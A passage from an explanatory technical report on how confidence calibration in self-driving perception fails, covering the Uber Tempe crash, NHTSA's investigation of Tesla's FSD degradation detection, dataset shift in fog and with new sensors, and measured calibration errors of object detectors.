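It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash by leading to inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the video of its operators. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

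Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The Tempe crash is good evidence that unstable classification can contribute to a death when a planner repeatedly discards an object's movement history, but it provides no evidence about whether Uber's classifier was well calibrated.

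### Tesla's degradation detection system

The second investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes Tesla cars. In a filing to the regulator, Tesla describes FSD as a Level 2 driver assistance system, which means the driver must still watch the road. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

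This system is meant to hand the decision to a person when the software cannot see well enough to drive, like the option to decline in Chow's rule. But the person needs time to look up, understand the danger and react, so a correct warning can still come too late.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA's opening document, alleged that the system failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA had narrowed the allegation to a failure by the system to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. This allegation concerns the system's assessment of its own limits, so it is more relevant to confidence than the Tempe crash.

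NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation with a second document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the warning was missing or too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

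The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. The estimate applies only to this update, so it does not rule out that a better detector could have affected the other six.

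The actual number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### From PE24031 to EA26002

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It has concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect or that earlier warnings would have prevented the crashes.

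On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them bear directly on confidence. NHTSA asked for:

- the confidence threshold that triggers each driver alert;
- how the system identifies an obstruction to its view, for instance through confidence scores, and how long it takes to recognise the problem and alert the driver;
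- the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detection software, and how much of their training and test data represents fog, glare or dust;
- any changes since April 2023 that reduced false alarms and needless braking, and whether they led to more misses.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert can leave a driver unaware of the danger even when the detector works. The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) suggests that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but the document is not public, so this is a guess.

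Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those on alert thresholds and reducing false alarms, to 23 September. No public version of the answers is known. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records an earlier request by Tesla to keep one entire response confidential. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as continuing. As of early December, the investigation was not known to have closed or led to a recall.

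### Tesla's position

Tesla's website tells drivers that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but the company's other public claims have been much broader. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether 15 examples are accurate, including a post in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In April 2025 Tesla said a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature.

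Musk argues that radar adds more noise than useful information. He told Electrek that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar, though he conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone. Under the Bayesian rule for combining sensors, noise alone does not make the combined probability worse if the radar's probabilities are calibrated. If pedestrians and other shapes are equally common, a radar that cannot tell them apart should report a 0.50 probability of a pedestrian, which is odds of 1 and leaves the camera's probability unchanged. Radar makes the combined probability worse if it is overconfident or if its errors tend to coincide with the camera's. Musk's argument is therefore stronger against a poorly calibrated radar than against radar in general.

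### Why a missing warning is not a measured calibration error

A degradation detector can work like a classifier with two classes, "clear" and "degraded". Suppose that in a certain kind of haze, the cameras are too impaired to drive safely in 30% of cases. A detector that gives "degraded" a probability of 0.02 in this haze is badly miscalibrated. A detector that gives it 0.30 is calibrated, but it still won't trigger a warning if Tesla has set the alert threshold at 0.50. If a missed warning is 19 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold should be 0.05, so the second detector fails because its threshold is too high. A third detector might be too slow, reaching the right probability only half a second before the crash. NHTSA's published findings are compatible with all three explanations.

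The crashes also cannot provide the rates needed to assess calibration. They came to NHTSA's attention because something went wrong, and a reliability diagram would have to include the drives through glare and fog that ended safely. NHTSA could use the counts it requested in July to calculate how often the detector is right at one threshold, but to check whether the detector's scores are calibrated, it would need the score and the true condition in each case.

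An object detector's ECE normally covers only the boxes the detector draws, so it would leave out the vehicles that FSD never detected. If a detector draws no box around a car, there is no confidence to compare with its accuracy. A detector can therefore have a low ECE and still miss the car in front.

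## Why confidence goes wrong in conditions the classifier has not met

A classifier's calibration holds only for a particular distribution of data. When that distribution changes, as when a car first drives in fog, the effect on confidence depends on which part of the distribution changes.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the right answer. There are two ways to write how often each pair of input and answer occurs:

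P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of class y given that input. P(y) is how common a class is, and P(x | y) is how often that class produces a given input. Researchers name the main kinds of change after the probability that changes.

| Change | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for any given input | A car trained in suburbs moves to a city centre and meets more crowded crossings |
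| Label shift | How common each class is | What each class looks like | Pedestrians are more common outside a school at closing time |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Often, how common each input is | One country's labels count a scooter rider as a pedestrian, another's as a cyclist |

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can spoil calibration even when the objects in each class look the same as before. Suppose a certain blurred outline is twice as common among pedestrians as among other objects. Where pedestrians and other objects are equally common, the odds that the outline is a pedestrian are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Where only one object in ten is a pedestrian, the odds are 2 × 1/9, a probability of 0.18. A classifier calibrated where the two groups are equally common would still report 0.67 where pedestrians are rarer.

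Concept shift is the hardest to guard against. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case of a two-class task in which every probability p becomes 1 − p, so a classifier that did well before the change must do badly after it.

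Most research on calibration in new conditions assumes covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this assumption natural when the input causes the answer. But in driving, the pedestrian causes the image, so the assumption needs another justification. That justification is that the image contains enough information to determine the answer. If an image clearly shows a pedestrian, "pedestrian" is the right answer in any weather.

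### Fog, snow and night

In light fog, images have less contrast but people are still recognisable. This is covariate shift, because the inputs change while the correct labels stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studies satellite images degraded by cloud, noise and blur, and counts such degradation as covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered.

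In dense fog, the correct label may not be recoverable from the image. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) cites an earlier finding that covariate shift carries over to transformed data only if the transformation is invertible, meaning the original can be recovered. Light fog is roughly invertible because software can restore much of the contrast. Dense fog can turn a pedestrian and a signpost into the same grey smudge, and no software can then distinguish them.

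Suppose a camera records 100 such smudges on clear days, all from very distant objects, and 2 of them are pedestrians. A calibrated detector gives each smudge a 0.02 probability of being a pedestrian. In fog, nearer objects produce another 300 identical smudges, of which 78 are pedestrians. In total, 80 of the 400 smudges are pedestrians, a rate of 0.20. The input is the same but the right probability is ten times as high, so the relation between input and answer has changed. This kind of change could cause the error in the earlier braking example, where a detector reported 0.02 for shapes that were pedestrians 20% of the time.

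A network that receives the whole image can do better, because haze elsewhere in the picture helps distinguish an object blurred by fog from one blurred by distance. But if the training data includes no fog, the network has no labeled hazy images to learn from. Covariate shift, which assumes that the probability of each label given the image stays the same, then holds only trivially, because hazy images have no clear-day probability to compare against.

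Snow and darkness can bring several kinds of change at once. Snow whitens the ground, which gives the classifier new inputs. It also keeps some cyclists at home, which changes the class frequencies, and hides road signs, which removes evidence. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the headlights may be invisible in the image. Correcting for class frequencies alone would fix only part of the resulting error.

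### What a new sensor changes

Two different sensors on the same street in the same weather give the classifier different inputs, but the class frequencies do not change because the traffic is the same. If the new sensor records less detail than the old one, the relation between input and answer can also change, as it does in dense fog. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) notes that most existing work assumes developers train and tune a perception model for one fixed set of sensors.

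Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a camera pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, its reading varies by about 1%. A pixel half as wide collects 2,500, so its reading varies by about 2%. At night, a pixel that collects only 100 varies by about 10%. The camera's electronics add more noise.

Pixel size also determines how much detail an image contains. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) simulated cameras with pixels from 1.5 to 6 micrometres wide. Networks trained on images from the smallest pixels transferred best to Cityscapes, the most finely sampled of three driving datasets, while 3-micrometre pixels worked best for another dataset, BDD. The networks had apparently adapted to a particular level of detail as well as to the objects.

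Sensors also differ in how they respond to colour and brightness. According to *ISP4ML* (2019), the statistics of raw images can differ drastically between types of sensor, and manufacturing variation makes even individual devices differ. An image signal processor, which converts raw data into standard colour pictures, removes part of the difference. *UniISP* (2026) trained such a processor on low-light images from a Sony camera. The processor produced acceptable pictures from a Nikon camera, but a version trained on Nikon images gave more natural colours. Even a single camera produces different data when its settings change. The ImageNet-ES dataset, described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), captures these shifts by varying a real camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture.

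Lidars differ in ways that include beam layout, rotation rate and range noise (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026, *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*). The lidar used for the driving dataset KITTI has 64 beams and scans 10 times a second, while the one used for nuScenes has 32 beams and scans 20 times.

*MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four roadside lidars with vertical beam spacings from 2° to 0.1°. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away covers about 2.4° of the view, so only one or two beams hit the pedestrian at a spacing of 2°, but about 24 do at 0.1°. A classifier trained on the finer pattern and then used with the coarser one would have to recognise people from one or two lines of points, which a signpost could also produce. The total number of beams only partly indicates how many will hit a pedestrian,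 because some lidars concentrate their beams where objects are likely to be. If the 80-beam lidar in the test had spaced its beams evenly, only about a third as many would have hit the pedestrian.

**Mounting position.** *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) simulates the same scenes from the camera positions of an SUV and of a subcompact car, whose cameras are 50 centimetres lower. This difference can mislead a network that judges distance from where an object meets the road in the image. From a height of 1.5 metres, a point on a flat road 20 metres ahead appears 4.3° below the horizon. From 1 metre, a point at the same angle is 13.3 metres ahead. A network trained at the greater height and used at the lower one would therefore estimate that a pedestrian 13.3 metres away is 20 metres away.

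*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) found a related fault in a driving network that uses the camera's position to compute where things are in space. Moving the camera worsened the network's performance, mainly because the computed positions then formed patterns that were absent from its training data. Lidar positions vary too. According to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), the nuScenes car has one lidar on its roof, while commercial buses often have lidars at their corners. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical scenes with many camera arrangements and found that a measure of the difference between two arrangements correlates strongly with the loss in performance.

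Radar measures distance and speed directly, but it records no colour and much less shape than a camera. *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2025) found radar generally better suited than a camera to predicting the paths of surrounding vehicles. But a network built for camera images cannot simply take radar data as input, so developers who switch to radar have to train a new network. A temperature fitted to the old network's scores does not apply to the new one.

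### Why accuracy can fall faster than confidence

Guo and colleagues argued that training keeps raising a network's confidence even after its answers are right. With two classes and a score gap g in favour of the right answer, the negative log-likelihood is ln(1 + exp(−g)), which keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the scores grow without limit if the training data is perfectly separable.

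Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, split a network's raw scores into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a magnitude, which affects only the confidence. As they trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the magnitude grew both for such photographs and for pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same effect of long training in two newer networks, a vision transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. Both were best calibrated early on, and further training made them only slightly more accurate but much more overconfident.

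Developers can check the score gaps against labels for clear-day images and correct the gaps. In fog, the network applies the same weights to different pixels. If the training data includes no fog, training has not linked a score gap of 4 in fog to any particular accuracy.

Confidence may still fall in fog, because weaker visual features often produce smaller gaps. Lehmann and colleagues suggest why it can fall too little. They compared networks pretrained on satellite images with ones pretrained on ordinary photographs. When they degraded the test images, the satellite networks' internal representations changed less but lost just as much information about the right answer, and the networks' confidence barely responded. These networks may have learned during pretraining to ignore such disturbances. Similarly, a network that has learned to ignore haze could remain confident when haze hides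 the object. Lehmann and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

### The theorem of Hein and colleagues

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that some networks give near-certain answers arbitrarily far from anything in their training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the raw scores are

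f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. The argument multiplies an input x by a growing number α:

1. Beyond some value of α, the input αx stays in one region for good, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex.
2. In that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every x one class has the highest rate. Its lead over the others grows without limit, and its confidence approaches 1.

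For almost every x and every ε > 0, there is an α at which the network gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Suppose there are two classes and the top score exceeds the other by 0.5 × α. The confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. With a temperature of 5, it still reaches 0.99995, but at α = 100. Declining to answer when confidence is low does not help, because the confidence here is very high. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples, instead give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

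The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. This condition matters more for cars, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Fog also tends to pull pixel values towards a common grey rather than multiply them all by a large number. Vision transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the proof does not cover them. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict how confident a camera network will be in fog, but it shows that high confidence does not prove an input is familiar.

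### One temperature for two conditions

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives every image a score gap of 4, on clear days and in fog. Its uncorrected confidence is 0.98, but it is right 88% of the time on clear days and 70% of the time in fog. To make the confidence equal an accuracy A, the temperature must be

T = 4 / ln(A / (1 − A))

| Images | Accuracy | Temperature needed | Confidence at T = 3.0 | Confidence minus accuracy |
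|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 4.7 | 0.79 | +0.09 |
| Even mixture | 0.79 | 3.0 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

A temperature fitted to the even mixture gives an ECE of zero on that mixture, but the confidence is wrong by 0.09 in each condition. A more elaborate adjustment of the scores would not help either, because the scores here are identical in both conditions, unlike in the first example with clear days and fog. The adjustment would need other information, such as whether the image shows fog.

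An error of this size can change what the car does. Suppose the classifier's output in fog is "no pedestrian", and the reported probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.21 when the true probability is 0.30. If the braking threshold is 0.25, the car drives on when it should brake.

The fitted temperature also depends on the mix of clear-day and foggy images. With nine clear-day images for every foggy one, it drops to about 2.2, and the overconfidence in fog rises to 0.16. The error can be even larger in a third condition, such as heavy snow. If accuracy there is 0.60, the temperature of 3.0 leaves the classifier overconfident by 0.19.

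### Whether a more accurate classifier solves the problem

Developers can limit overconfidence by building a more accurate classifier, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and so overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate. If the classifier in the example were right 99% of the time in fog, it could be overconfident by at most 0.01. Even that may be too much for a car designed to treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, since its braking threshold is also about 0.01.

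The best evidence for the objection comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 420 classifiers trained on eight tasks. The shifts included new medical scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras, but none of the tasks involved driving. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated after a shift than classifiers trained from scratch. In a further test, this advantage came from the pretraining and not from the size of the models. But recalibrating the classifiers built on foundation models still improved their calibration significantly, especially when the calibration set included a few unrelated pictures of textures.

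Hekler and colleagues found that some newer networks became better calibrated under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs, the ECE of three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks had started out underconfident, and the shift partly corrected this by raising their confidence relative to their accuracy. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on skin images, ECE rose with the error rate again. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from the training, particularly from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. There may be no comparable stock of data for a new type of lidar.

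Accuracy on clean data is also a weak guide to calibration after a shift. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, by accuracy on clean images and by calibration under moderate cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They trained only a small classifier on top of each encoder, so retraining the whole network might give better results. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models were usually more accurate at answering questions about medical images, but they were better calibrated in only 8 of 15 comparisons with smaller versions.

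Dense fog also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Of the 400 grey smudges in the earlier example, 320 are not pedestrians. A classifier with only the smudge to go on is most accurate if it always answers "no pedestrian", which is right 80% of the time. A model trained on labelled images from fog could learn to output a confidence of 0.80. A model that outputs 0.99 is overconfident by 0.19, however accurate it is on clear days.

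## Measured confidence errors in bad weather and on new sensors

The first large benchmark of this problem was Google's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). It compared many methods of estimating a network's uncertainty on classification tasks and tracked accuracy and calibration as the data moved away from the training set. Heavier damage to the test images made calibration worse. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites this result as a warning that methods which calibrate a network on familiar data may fail in a car.

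Later researchers moved from classifying whole images to the tasks a car performs, such as finding objects and labelling every pixel of a road scene, and tested on photographs taken in real fog and darkness.

### Five detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without adjustment on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, another driving dataset. The detectors had to find cars, buses, trucks and people. A predicted box counted as correct if it had the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box was above 0.50. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

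The study's detection score is mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and draws few false boxes. For each detector, the table shows the share of this score lost at night and the ECE in each condition.

| Detector | Score lost at night | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
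| YOLOv8m | 53% | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 54% | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 63% | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

As theory would suggest, Faster R-CNN and DETR had a higher ECE in every kind of bad weather than on clear days. DETR was probably overconfident, since its ECE at night was 0.579 and at most 35% of its boxes for any class were right. But its ECE was already 0.44 on clear days, when it was also by far the weakest of the five detectors, and bad weather added only 0.14.

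The three YOLO models lost more than half their detection score at night, yet their ECE fell slightly, as it did in every other kind of bad weather.

Part of the drop in score comes from weighting the four classes equally in the average, although the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and only 22 trucks. The three YOLO models' scores fell by 22% to 28% for cars, 35% to 42% for people and 85% to 91% for trucks. Each model found only 5 of the 22 trucks. The drops for cars and people are still large enough to need another explanation.

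The clear images also come from a different dataset than the bad-weather images, so the place, the camera and the labelling can differ along with the weather. A test on clear-day images from ACDC would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of changing datasets.

### Missed objects do not enter the ECE

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The YOLO models' precision in detecting people barely changed at night, but their recall fell sharply.

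| Detector, people only | Precision, clear | Precision, night | Recall, clear | Recall, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 69% | 73% | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 74% | 78% | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 75% | 74% | 55% | 36% |

A detector's ECE compares confidence with precision, so it cannot measure this loss. Suppose a set of clear-day images and a set of night images each contain 100 pedestrians. In the day images, the detector draws 60 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.75, and 45 are right. In the night images, it draws 32 boxes with the same confidence, and 24 are right. The ECE is zero for both sets, although the detector misses 55 pedestrians in the day images and 76 in the night images.

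Faster R-CNN failed in a different way, by drawing many more false boxes in rain. Its precision for cars fell from 48% on clear days to 26% in rain, while its recall barely changed, from 81% to 79%. False boxes count in the ECE, which would explain why its ECE rose while the YOLO models' did not. Choosing between the detectors by ECE alone would therefore take into account Faster R-CNN's false boxes but not the YOLO models' misses.

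Researchers knew of this flaw before Mahin and colleagues' study. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, lists ignoring missed objects among the known faults of the usual evaluation. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) examined all the probabilities that detectors assign, including the probability of "background" (no object). The highest probability for each prediction was fairly well calibrated, but the others were not. The review therefore recommends measures that count background predictions as well as right and wrong boxes. A car that brakes at a 5% chance of a pedestrian is acting on one of these lower probabilities.

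### Low-scoring boxes can hide a large error

A detector may also output many boxes with very low confidence. These boxes are well calibrated because nearly all of them are wrong, and they can outweigh the few boxes that a car would act on when the calibration error is averaged over all boxes.

Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 9 are right, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.80, of which 60 are right. Confidence matches accuracy for the low-scoring boxes and exceeds it by 0.20 for the others. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, about the same as the YOLO models had on clear days. If the detector draws the same 900 low-scoring boxes at night but only 50 confident ones, with the same gap between confidence and accuracy, the ECE drops to about 0.01. Without the low-scoring boxes, the ECE is 0.20 in both conditions.

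Low-scoring boxes may explain the small ECE of the YOLO models in the weather study, but this is uncertain because Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest confidence at which they counted a box.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) showed in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* that adding useless boxes to a detector's output can make it appear better calibrated. Researchers commonly keep up to 100 boxes per image, even on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with an average of 7.3 objects each. One detector, ATSS, output 86.4 boxes per image. Oksuz and colleagues filled the unused places, up to 100, with one-pixel boxes that had zero confidence. These boxes match no object, so their zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. The more they added, the better calibrated the detector appeared, while its average precision did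 not change.

The remedy is to discard boxes below a confidence cut-off before measuring calibration, as a working car would do. But the choice of cut-off can change how detectors rank. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024). RS R-CNN was the worst calibrated at the customary cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They recommend setting each detector's cut-off where it makes the fewest errors overall on labelled data. In Oksuz and colleagues' tests, that cut-off was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and both detectors then output about six boxes per image.

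### Calibration in simulated fog

Kuzucu and colleagues applied their rules to driving scenes. They trained a detector called Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of German streets photographed mostly by day and in good weather. They tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images, similar images with synthetic fog, and images with a mix of artificial damage such as noise and blur.

To measure calibration, they compared each box's confidence with its overlap with the real object. In a calibrated detector, boxes with a confidence of 0.80 have an average overlap of 0.80. They measured detection with an error that combines false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes, and ranges from 0 for a perfect detector to 1. They also tried isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a step function that never decreases, and fitted that function on clear images only. TCD, in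 the last column, is a competing method meant to improve calibration during training.

| Test images | Detection error | Calibration error, unadjusted | With isotonic regression | With TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.168 |
| Synthetic fog | 0.694 | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
| Mixed damage | 0.802 | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.232 |

The unadjusted detector made many more detection errors in fog, but its calibration error fell slightly. The same puzzle arose with YOLO, but low-scoring boxes cannot be the cause here because Kuzucu and colleagues discard them. Missed objects are still a plausible cause, since they raise the detection error without changing the calibration error.

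The correction fitted on clear images also kept almost all of its benefit in fog. It lost much of that benefit under mixed damage, but the detector was still better calibrated than with no correction. TCD improved calibration on ordinary images, but in fog it left a larger calibration error than the unadjusted detector had.

Synthetic fog is a mild test in one respect, because the streets, camera and traffic stay the same. It therefore isolates the effect of haze better than comparing BDD100K with ACDC does, but it may omit other effects of real fog, such as wet lenses and drivers switching on their headlights.

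DETR's design may not be the cause of its large ECE in the weather study. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes for four times as long and with larger images, its calibration error by the usual measure fell from 0.138 to 0.029. Mahin and colleagues gave all five detectors the same number of passes through the training data, which may have suited some of them better than others.

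Oksuz and colleagues also found that calibration did not worsen when images were degraded. They trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, on the driving dataset nuImages and corrected their confidence with a straight line fitted on other nuImages images. They then tested the detectors on 45,000 images from BDD100K and on artificially damaged versions of those images. With the damaged images, Faster R-CNN's detection error rose from 0.731 to 0.830, while its calibration error fell from 0.095 to 0.072. ATSS's detection error rose from 0.715 to 0.815, and its calibration error fell from 0.088 to 0.068. However, the systems could refuse an image, and the test rules did not penalise them for refusing the most badly damaged ones, so some of the stability may come from leaving out the hardest images.

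### Corrections fitted on a different dataset

A developer who has no labelled data from the target domain has to use a correction from another source, and the results vary widely.

Kuzucu and colleagues took a detector trained on COCO with a calibration error of 0.128. Isotonic regression fitted on held-out COCO images reduced the error to 0.013, but fitting it on Objects365, another large collection of everyday photographs, raised the error from 0.128 to 0.142. Using data from a different dataset can also harm detection. When Kuzucu and colleagues used BDD100K images to set both the temperature and the confidence cut-offs of the Cityscapes detector, its detection error rose from 0.572 to 0.603 because the cut-offs no longer suited Cityscapes.

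Oksuz and colleagues' figures suggest when borrowing helps. They fitted corrections on COCO for four detectors and tested them on 45,000 Objects365 images.

| Detector | Calibration error before | After a straight-line correction fitted on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.433 | 0.177 |
| RS R-CNN | 0.320 | 0.174 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| ATSS | 0.157 | 0.168 |

After the correction, all four detectors had an error of about 0.16 to 0.18, regardless of their starting error. The correction removed the large overconfidence that Faster R-CNN would have shown on any photographs, but not the error caused by the new dataset. Detectors that had little of that overconfidence gained nothing. The same method worked better on driving scenes. With corrections fitted on nuImages, it cut the error on BDD100K from 0.265 to 0.098 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.168 to 0.090 for ATSS.

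### Adjusting confidence by how familiar an object looks

A fixed correction treats every box the same way. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) make the correction depend on how closely the object resembles the training data. They work with two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and the other a lidar.

Both detectors start with 900 queries, which are lists of 256 numbers. As the network processes a scene, each query comes to describe one possible object. The method has four steps:

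1. Run the detector on its training data and keep the queries that matched real objects.
2. Fit a statistical model of how densely such queries are packed in each region of the 256-dimensional space. A query in a sparse region describes an unusual object.
3. For each new query, compute z, which expresses how far its density lies above or below the average for the calibration data, in standard deviations.
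4. Use z to adjust the correction for that one object.

For temperature scaling, step 4 takes the form

T(z) = T × (1 + γ × tanh(s × z))

T is the ordinary temperature, and s is a fitted number that sets how strongly the density affects the temperature. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, γ limits the adjustment. Beemelmanns and colleagues set γ to 0.2 for class confidence, so an ordinary temperature of 2 can vary only between 1.6 and 2.4. An object with a raw score of 4 would normally get a confidence of 0.88. If the object looked unlike anything in the training data, its confidence would drop no lower than 0.84. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but it also keeps the method from correcting severe overconfidence. The version based on isotonic regression instead adds z, multiplied by a fitted weight, to the confidence and fits the staircase to the sum.

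Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the detectors on nuScenes, fitted the corrections on 40% of its validation data and tested on the rest. They also tested on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that applies artificial snow, fog, blur and sensor faults to nuScenes at three levels of severity. In another test, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The figures below are calibration errors averaged over twelve confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, with a separate correction for each class of object.

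| Detector and test | No correction | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary data | 0.086 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Camera, artificial damage | 0.130 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
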